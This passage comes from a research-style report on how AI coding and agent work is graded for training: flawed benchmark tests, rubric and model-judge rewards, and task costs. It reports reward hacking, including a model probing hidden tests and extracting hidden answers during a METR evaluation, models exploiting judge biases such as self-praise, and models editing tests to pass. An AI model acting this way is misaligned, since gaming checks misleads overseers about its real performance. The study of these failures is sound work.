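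Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of these faults, and notes that the models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The study is therefore better evidence of what the tests can detect than of what the models could do. But the tests matter more to a developer who uses them for training, because passing patches earn the same reward whether or not maintainers would accept them.

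The two studies give better evidence that tests miss a lot even in small tasks than that they miss more in larger ones. In the first study, the human solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average, and none of the AI solutions that passed the tests were acceptable. In the second, the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, and about half of the passing solutions were acceptable. But the first study had only four passing solutions, all from one older model, and the two studies used different reviewers. In the second study, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four of the earlier solutions had. METR warns that the results aren't strictly comparable.

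### Two kinds of faulty test

METR mostly looked at work that had passed, so it mostly found bad work that the tests had accepted. When its maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI started from problems that a model often failed, and found much more valid work that the tests had rejected.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem, for example, is to improve a code-analysis tool's diagrams. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation",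 a name that the problem never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three that the original programmers had fixed together.

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so flaws are probably rarer among the rest. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

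OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34%.

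This second audit also looked for tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that lets bad work through doesn't produce a failure.

Models score up to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so they must pass some of its broken tasks. Some of the tests must accept incomplete work, or models must guess or remember what faulty tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required that parameter, but the problem didn't mention it.

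The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a benchmark score, since one lowers the score and the other raises it, but they don't cancel out in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with GRPO on the diagram problem, and four of its eight attempts are correct. If none of them happens to use the name that the tests expect, all eight fail and the model learns nothing, which wastes computing power but doesn't harm the model. If one correct attempt does use the name, it gets an advantage of +2.65. The other three correct attempts get −0.38, the same as the four wrong ones, so training makes three correct solutions less likely just because they used a different name. Over many such tasks, the model would learn to guess the habits of the people who write tests.

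Tests that accept bad work are worse for training. Suppose that of eight attempts, one solves the whole problem and three skip a requirement the tests don't cover. All four pass and get an advantage of +1, so three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to incomplete work. As training continues, the model produces more of whatever passes, and skipping a requirement is usually easier than meeting it.

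### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. It comes from the same gap between proxy and goal, but training makes the model more likely to exploit it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces every attempt that passes.

Long tasks make this worse even if the grader is no weaker. The model in the step-chain example completes 2.8% of ten-step tasks and 0.08% of twenty-step tasks. Suppose it also finds a shortcut in 0.5% of its attempts at either, such as copying the answer from a file left in the sandbox. If training raises the probability of every passing approach by the same factor until all attempts pass, the model will do the ten-step task properly about 85% of the time, but the twenty-step task only about 14% of the time. Partial credit for legitimate progress would help, as would removing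 the file once someone notices it.

METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested in the same set-up, and its estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating attempts.

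| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. A grader that checked only whether the tests passed would have produced the highest estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. When it left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

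METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The attempts took place in an evaluation, so they don't show that training had taught the model to cheat. But training on the same tasks with a grader that missed the cheating would have rewarded it.

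### Benchmarks that kept human graders

Some benchmarks of whole tasks don't use automatic graders. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. Three evaluators read each client's brief, compare the AI's work with the professional's, and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The majority decides. The researchers had tried detailed lists of criteria for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

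The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but they could have agreed about that often by chance. At launch, the best AI agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators to compare the work of two AI agents, with a tie as a third option. The evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time on these comparisons, well above the 33% expected by chance. The researchers expect agreement on the main measure to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

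A judgment takes 11.4 minutes on average, which is surprisingly quick for such large projects. At that speed, one person could judge as many attempts as Mehta and colleagues' model made in training, about 13,600, in 2,600 hours, or a little over a working year. A large developer could pay for that. Training would have to pause after every round while people judged the results, and the developer would need far more than 240 projects, but the cost of grading alone doesn't rule out training with human graders, at least when they can judge the work quickly.

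Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark launched in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from a better set-up, since the centre, which created the benchmark with Scale AI, also gave the newer models professional software and a second AI that criticised drafts.

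The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the grading with an AI judge that opens both versions of a project in ordinary applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. So people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and at least 55% of the Opus 4.8 ones.

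The judge seems to accept too much work because inspecting it requires the same computer skills that the AI models lack when doing it. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make the attractive picture separately. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see this, but a judge that can't use the software reliably will miss it. The judge ranked the AI models almost as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could track relative progress even though its acceptance rates were far too high.

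OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also uses human graders, but automation is less of a problem for it. Its 1,320 tasks come from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average, though some take weeks. For a published set of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compare the work of people and models without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour, so judging as many attempts as in Mehta and colleagues' run would take about seven working years. At first, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In later results, the top model did so in roughly 74%.

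Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the above-chance agreement that experts did. It agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because it is based on an OpenAI model and models often favour their own answers. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, mostly for practical reasons such as needing internet access or a programming language that the grader couldn't run, and they still recommend human experts.

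The low agreement between experts matters as much as the grader's shortcomings. If two professionals often prefer different versions of a report, the task doesn't meet Wei's first condition, objective truth, and a better grader can't fix that.

Even human graders judge only the part of a job that the benchmark includes. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions. GDPval, for example, gives the model all the necessary background in the prompt, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants before starting.

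### How far size predicts gradability

Within one kind of work, larger tasks usually have more requirements, and tests are likely to miss more of them. But size is a poor guide to which kinds of work are hard to grade. Mazeika and colleagues left out several hard-to-grade kinds of freelance work, and few of their reasons had to do with length. For example, they excluded search engine optimisation because the results take time to appear, and tutoring because it requires interaction with a client. They also excluded back-end development, which is work on the parts of a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily assess it on a web page, although programs can often test it well.

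Task size doesn't reliably predict whether a model will succeed. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken a professional longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The step-chain example, in which longer tasks are always harder, may therefore describe software better than it describes freelance work in general.

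Large tasks that have automatic graders are also not typical of large tasks in general. METR could compare tests with human review only on issues that had good tests, and it suspects that such issues are more clearly defined than most. Benchmark designers who want automatic grading will tend to choose the same kind of task. Success with large, testable software projects therefore doesn't show that someone could write equally good tests for a week of management consulting.

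But some large tasks have simple checks because they have one measurable goal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, discusses KernelBench-Mega, a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, which are programs that run calculations on graphics processors. An engineer may spend weeks making a kernel faster, but a computer can run the result, compare its output with that of a slower version known to be correct, and measure the time. The check has to use new inputs, because otherwise a program that just returned a stored answer would look extremely fast. Clark considers the benchmark a meaningful sign of how good AI systems are becoming at building themselves, so work with a simple check can still be important.

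A mathematical proof can take years to find, but a proof assistant, such as the program Lean, can verify one written in its formal language by checking every step. Unlike the tests for the diagram problem, it accepts any valid proof, however unusual. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do that once, before training starts.

Some very small tasks have no automatic check. METR gives the example of documentation, which is hard to grade with a program even though a person can write a page of it in an hour. The choice of a research question is even harder to grade. The question may be a single sentence, but experts can disagree about whether it is worth asking, and finding out who was right may take years of research.

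## Rubrics and model judges as graders

Many tasks have no fixed answer but still have qualities that people can list. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an attempt, and a model judge is a language model that does the scoring. With the two together, a developer can turn an open-ended task, such as giving medical advice, into a training environment. An expert or a language model writes a rubric for each task and gives every criterion a weight. The judge reads an attempt and decides which criteria it meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

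r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides the attempt meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. GRPO can use this reward like any other score. A pass-or-fail test is the special case in which a program checks a single criterion.

### Four criteria and one generous judge

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, and the table shows how two invented answers score on four of them. The cautious answer applies the formula and recommends 150 units without saying why. The risky answer recommends all 780 units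 and adds a stock warning against overcorrecting.

| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Risky answer, strict judge | Risky answer, generous judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the acidity at first | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Mentions that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
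| Reward | 16 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The generous judge gives credit for the third criterion because the warning is on the right topic, even though the warning explains nothing. That one mistake puts the risky answer ahead. If a group of eight attempts contains four of each answer, GRPO gives every risky answer an advantage of +1 and every cautious one −1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap. The model can add the same warning to every answer about dosage, so training will spread it to answers well beyond this patient's case.

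### What rubric training has achieved

In a paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 attempts per question and using GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge.

In one experiment, the researchers used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for each. They trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and set aside 1,000 for testing. In the rubric versions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score out of ten, which generally worked better than the weighted sum.

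| Training method | Score on held-out HealthBench conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

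HealthBench has no answer key that a program could check responses against, but researchers trained on it using only its conversations, its rubrics and a cheap judge model. They could also replace the physician-written rubrics with model-written ones, as long as the model had reference answers to work from.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini also did the final scoring. Some of the gain may come from answers that suit this judge. On GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions hardly depend on a judge, the best rubric method beat training on plain scores by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

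The researchers also tested judges of several sizes on pairs of answers, one approved by practitioners and the other a deliberately spoiled version of it. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with the rubric than without it, and small judges improved the most. But a judge that can spot planted faults may still miss the faults of a model trained with it as the grader. The researchers didn't have people rate the trained model's answers.

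Rubrics may matter less than having something to compare an attempt with. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary chat requests and tested it on five benchmarks of conversation and writing in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. Its average score rose from 24.3 to 35.8 with plain scores from a judge, to 39.9 when the judge compared each attempt with a response by GPT-4o, and to 40.1 with rubrics. GPT-4o also did the final scoring, which may have favoured the method that used GPT-4o's responses as the standard.

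The same researchers raised the result further, to 50.2, by having the judge write criticism as well as scores. When nearly all attempts at a task fail, the model reads its failed attempts and the criticism, then tries again, and a successful rewrite joins the group. This gives GRPO a training signal from a group that would otherwise have provided none. On a stronger Qwen model, the advantage over rubrics was much smaller, 69.3 against 67.1.

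### Giving judges evidence and finer scores

A model judge can write fluently about a subject without being able to tell whether an answer is right. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of long answers by the same model, one written with a relevant document available and the other from memory. The researchers counted the first as better. Four leading models, used as judges, chose that answer in 70% to 75% of pairs on general Wikipedia topics, 46% to 49% on scientific research and 33% to 51% on medicine. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges were no help on expert subjects, and some tended to prefer the answer written from memory.

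The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. It agreed with the labels 91% of the time. A similar judge trained on the same pairs without search tools reached 68%, so most of the gain came from searching. The first judge's average on two benchmarks from other groups was lower, at 78.5%, so it may also have learned to recognise how the researchers made the pairs.

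When this judge picked the better and worse answers for training another model, that model's average on three knowledge tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0%. Three volunteers rated the judge's written reasoning at 2.78 out of 3, compared with 1.93 for a rival judge. The volunteers didn't rate the trained model's answers.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that judges give too many attempts the same score. On Terminal-Bench, an ordinary judge tied in 27% of comparisons. The paper's method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the attempt gets 4.4 instead of 4. This eliminates ties, so GRPO has score differences to learn from.

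As a check, the judge scored pairs of attempts, one that had passed the benchmark's own tests and one that had failed. It scored the passing attempt higher in 73.1% of pairs with the coarsest scale and 77.5% with a scale of 20 levels. Combining three narrower questions, such as whether the output had the right format, gave 78.3%. On videos of robots, the method also reduced the average error between an existing judge's ratings and those of human annotators from 1.11 to 0.72.

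For training, Kwok and colleagues added the judge's score to an ordinary automatic reward. In a simulated robot task, the model reached the same success rates with about 1.8 times fewer steps, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. On maths problems, the reduction in steps was only about 10%. Human ratings would add little here, since a program can check whether the robot succeeded or the answer is correct. The experiments show that a judge can give partial credit without anyone writing checkpoints, which is useful for long tasks, but not that the judge could replace the automatic reward.

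### When a model learns the judge

A judge's error rate before training doesn't reliably predict how it will perform during training. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of bad answers. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the model can't cause more of them, and training is slower but still favours good answers. The second accepts any bad answer that ends with a confident summary, as a tenth of them do at first. Training makes such summaries more common, until the second judge accepts nearly every answer.

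Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced biases of this kind by giving a small Qwen model a bonus whenever its answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise. In six of eight runs the model learned to exploit the bonus, while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On instruction-following tasks this took 116 training steps for the favoured words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. The model found a bias sooner if the feature already tended to occur in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with the quality of the answer.

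Ordinary training on HealthBench raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, below its starting score. Judges can also have such a bias without anyone planting it. *OPD Before RL* describes judges giving high scores to answers that simply claim to be correct. Its revised instructions tell the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfies each criterion about content.

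The same pattern appears with ordinary judges. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to a hard subset of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's continued rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the other judge's rose.

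In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three leading models that agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

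The judge gave undeserved credit for three main reasons, which were about equally common. It credited answers that met only part of a criterion with several parts, read in claims that the answers never made, or accepted something that was only related to what the criterion required. The stronger judge made these mistakes in almost the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

### Good judging of an incomplete rubric

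A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the model's medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

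The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but they can't list every way it might mislead. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

The panel consisted of models rather than people and may have its own biases. But model judges are known for preferring long answers, so this panel's preference for shorter ones is harder to dismiss. Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers, though. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with about seven expert-approved criteria per prompt, in which the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became 33% shorter. The experiment used only 402 prompts, and the researchers reported results on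 the same prompts they used to choose the best version of the model.

### What countermeasures achieve

Using a stronger judge helps most consistently. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model peaked at 29.3% on HealthBench with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, whereas with the strong judge it reached 31.6% and was still improving at the end. The stronger judge also more than halved the loss of overall quality, which the panel assessed without a rubric. Some loss remained because even a better judge doesn't grade qualities the rubric omits.

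Stronger judges cost more. Yang and colleagues report a roughly twentyfold difference between the two they used. At the prices they list, a judge that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs about 0.2 cents per attempt with GPT-4o-mini and 4.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mehta and colleagues' model made 13,600 attempts, and grading that many would cost about $30 with GPT-4o-mini or $600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Large developers can easily afford either, at least for work that a judge can read as text, so the failures of cheap judges may reflect academic budgets more than the limits of what those developers can do.

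Yang and colleagues' own remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one criterion always adding to its reward. All attempts at the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Late in training, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine.

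That slows the decline, but the science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak. Without the remedy it had reached 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have helped more than continuing with fewer criteria. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure the probability the model assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

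*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, and could be combined with any of the measures that act during training.

### Training without a grader

A developer can also train a model to imitate good solutions by having it predict them one token at a time. This requires no score, so developers can train on a benchmark without automatic grading if it comes with solutions.

Imitation brought large gains in several experiments on software and office work, such as those with EnvBench and LegoEnv. However, those experiments used only recorded attempts that had passed a program's check, so a grader had helped choose the examples. Work by experts doesn't need that filter, but the finished product usually doesn't show how the expert produced it.

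This may be why imitating expert answers came last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Right in the Right Way* when they trained a model on 22,000 human bug fixes that included the corrected code but not the programmer's reasoning. The model learned to make small changes, as people do, but not reliably correct ones. A model trained to imitate human stories became slightly worse at writing them, because its stories became less coherent and more repetitive.

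Damani and colleagues therefore used the demonstrations to improve a reward. They trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human work from the first model's. The reward was

(1 if the work passes the check, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced it)

Multiplying the two scores gives human-looking work a zero if it fails. The discriminator also keeps training, so if a trick becomes common in the model's work, the discriminator soon uses it to identify that work as artificial.

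In bug fixing, training with the discriminator raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept changes about as small as a person's. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. The discriminator also helped when the grader was flawed. In a number puzzle where the model could edit the tests that checked its answer, models trained only on the test results cheated in over 96% of attempts. With the discriminator, cheating fell to about 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations, which came from an OpenAI model, contained cheating.

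For stories, a model judge replaced the tests and compared each story with a human one. The model's win rate rose from 2% to 22% with training. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, decided the final comparisons. Damani and colleagues did not check the judge or the discriminator against readers' opinions, so it is unknown how much better people would find the stories.

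Without any check of correctness, the discriminator didn't improve accuracy at fixing bugs, and it improved the stories only slightly. Models seem to learn style from finished work more easily than correctness.

Published solutions may be more useful for grading than for imitation. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, giving the judge a reference answer raised the trained model's score from 23.9% to 31.7%, and giving a reference answer to the model that wrote the rubrics raised the trained model's score from 32.0% to 35.9%. So a benchmark that relies on human graders but publishes the professionals' finished work gives developers much of what they need to build an automatic grader.

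### How a benchmark can become gradable

How well a model judge can grade a task depends on the judge as well as the task. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with their panel on the same medical answers and rubrics, one small Qwen model agreed with the panel on 61.9% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and GPT-5 on 92.6%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that replacing a 30-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one raised its average accuracy from 84.9% to 89.4%. A benchmark that only people can grade when it comes out may therefore become usable for training later, without any change to its tasks.

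A model judge can grade a large task in parts, even if it can't assess the whole. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes training environments in which a model builds a web application. The rubric splits the job into separate requirements, such as what the page shows when it loads and what happens when someone clicks a button, and the judge checks each one. This suits work whose quality is roughly the sum of its parts, but it suits design less well, as the Remote Labor Index found.

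Models that learn to use professional software will be better at both completing and judging the projects in that benchmark. Two obstacles to training, a pass rate near zero and an unreliable grader, could then disappear at about the same time.

Better judges won't settle the kind of disagreement that GDPval's experts had, but a developer can still train a model toward what most experts prefer. A judge can also be useful even if it is reliable for only part of a training run. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, GPT-4o-mini was a poor judge by the end, but the model had improved for about 240 steps before its answers started to get worse.

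## What one published benchmark adds to a developer's training supply

A developer that can train on a benchmark may still gain little from it. If the developer could buy a hundred equally good tasks for $50,000, publishing a hundred such tasks for free helps it about as much as a $50,000 donation would. A benchmark's replacement cost is what a developer would pay to get equivalent training tasks elsewhere, which depends on what else it can buy or make. This cost roughly measures how much training on the benchmark could speed up capabilities.

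### What developers could already get in 2026

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a training task at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software task cost $20,000. The environment the model acts in can cost extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts a working copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

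Sellers can license the same tasks to several developers or to only one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a later investigation of sales to Chinese developers, gives the same multiple as an upper limit.

These per-task prices date from early 2026. Newer reports give budgets and revenues instead. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the data company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in twelve months on company data for training agents. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up sells financial training environments at a rate of tens of millions of dollars a year, according to its chief executive. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell Chinese developers roughly half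 a billion dollars' worth of data, including some environments.

How much any one developer spends is less clear. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but that doesn't mean it spent that much. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, gives a much lower estimate. It says Anthropic spends tens of millions a year with sellers of coding and computer-use environments, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. The two figures may not cover the same purchases, but the difference is large enough to affect the calculations below.

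Developers can buy whole tasks as well as component skills. Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a seller's catalogue, offers end-to-end tasks inside a realistic company, and its hardest tool-use tasks take 50 to 100 actions each. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, describes a pillow manufacturer that the data company Turing invented for training agents, with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip. Scale's catalogue also has training sets called "Terminal Bench" and "Tau 3", after well-known benchmarks. Scale promises that it keeps its products separate from benchmarks' test sets. A developer that wants to practise for a benchmark can therefore license similar tasks within weeks without using the published ones.

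Developers can also make tasks themselves. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a benchmark and task collection, builds software tasks. Its pipeline starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and keeps those that include tests and have a clear description. A language model works out how to install each project. The pipeline then runs the tests and keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the human fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. That leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

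### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

A developer who trains on a task pays for compute as well as for the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the compute cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They start from a price of $15 per million output tokens, which xAI charged for Grok 4 at the time, and expect each attempt at a task to use half a million tokens within a year. One attempt then costs $7.50, and a group of 64 costs $480. If the developer reuses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. With the 100,000-token attempts that were typical when they wrote, the total for five runs is $480.

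They conclude that developers should spend thousands of dollars on each task. They argue that data and computing power are complementary, so a developer that spends $2,400 on computation and $100 on a poor task wastes most of the $2,400. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year developers would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task. About halfway through that period, the top of Barber and Denain's range was $2,000, so prices were still below the predicted level.

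Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, and Dataconomy reports that it works with Anthropic. They are right that a bad task can cost more than it saves. But this doesn't show that developers should spend roughly as much on tasks as on computing power, because that depends on how much good tasks cost. Zeng and colleagues' problem generators and Zhang and colleagues' automatically repaired websites both supplied useful training tasks at little cost per task. Training on cheap tasks doesn't waste computing power if the tasks are good.

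The $2,400 is also uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt gives a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. He guesses that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer makes 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. A commenter on the essay, jsd, pointed out that Mechanize's 64 attempts in each of five runs make 320, which is within Greenblatt's range. So the two estimates differ mainly in the cost of one attempt.

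Part of the gap may come from using a selling price as a cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving its paying customers, or about 15 cents per dollar. If the same ratio held for Grok 4, Mechanize's $2,400 would be about $350 in costs, close to the $320 that Greenblatt's upper figure gives for 320 attempts. But Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. The selling price is the better measure for a company in that position, because training uses computing time it could have sold.

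Either way, developers still have to pay for a lot of computation to use free tasks. At Mechanize's figure, using a free task instead of a $200 one saves 8% of the combined cost of task and computation. Avoiding a $2,000 price saves 45%. Faulty tasks can cancel that saving. OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. A developer that trained on a free set like that, without knowing which tasks were broken, would spend about $3,600 on computation for every sound one. It would spend less overall by paying up to $1,200 each for tasks it knew were sound.

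### Better environments and the existing trend

Greenblatt's essay addresses a common prediction from 2025 that AI would improve unusually fast once developers replaced their poor training environments with good ones. He agrees that better environments will drive a substantial part of progress. But he thinks they already drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend that people extrapolate includes their effect. Steady trends in AI are the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without new advances, progress would slow.

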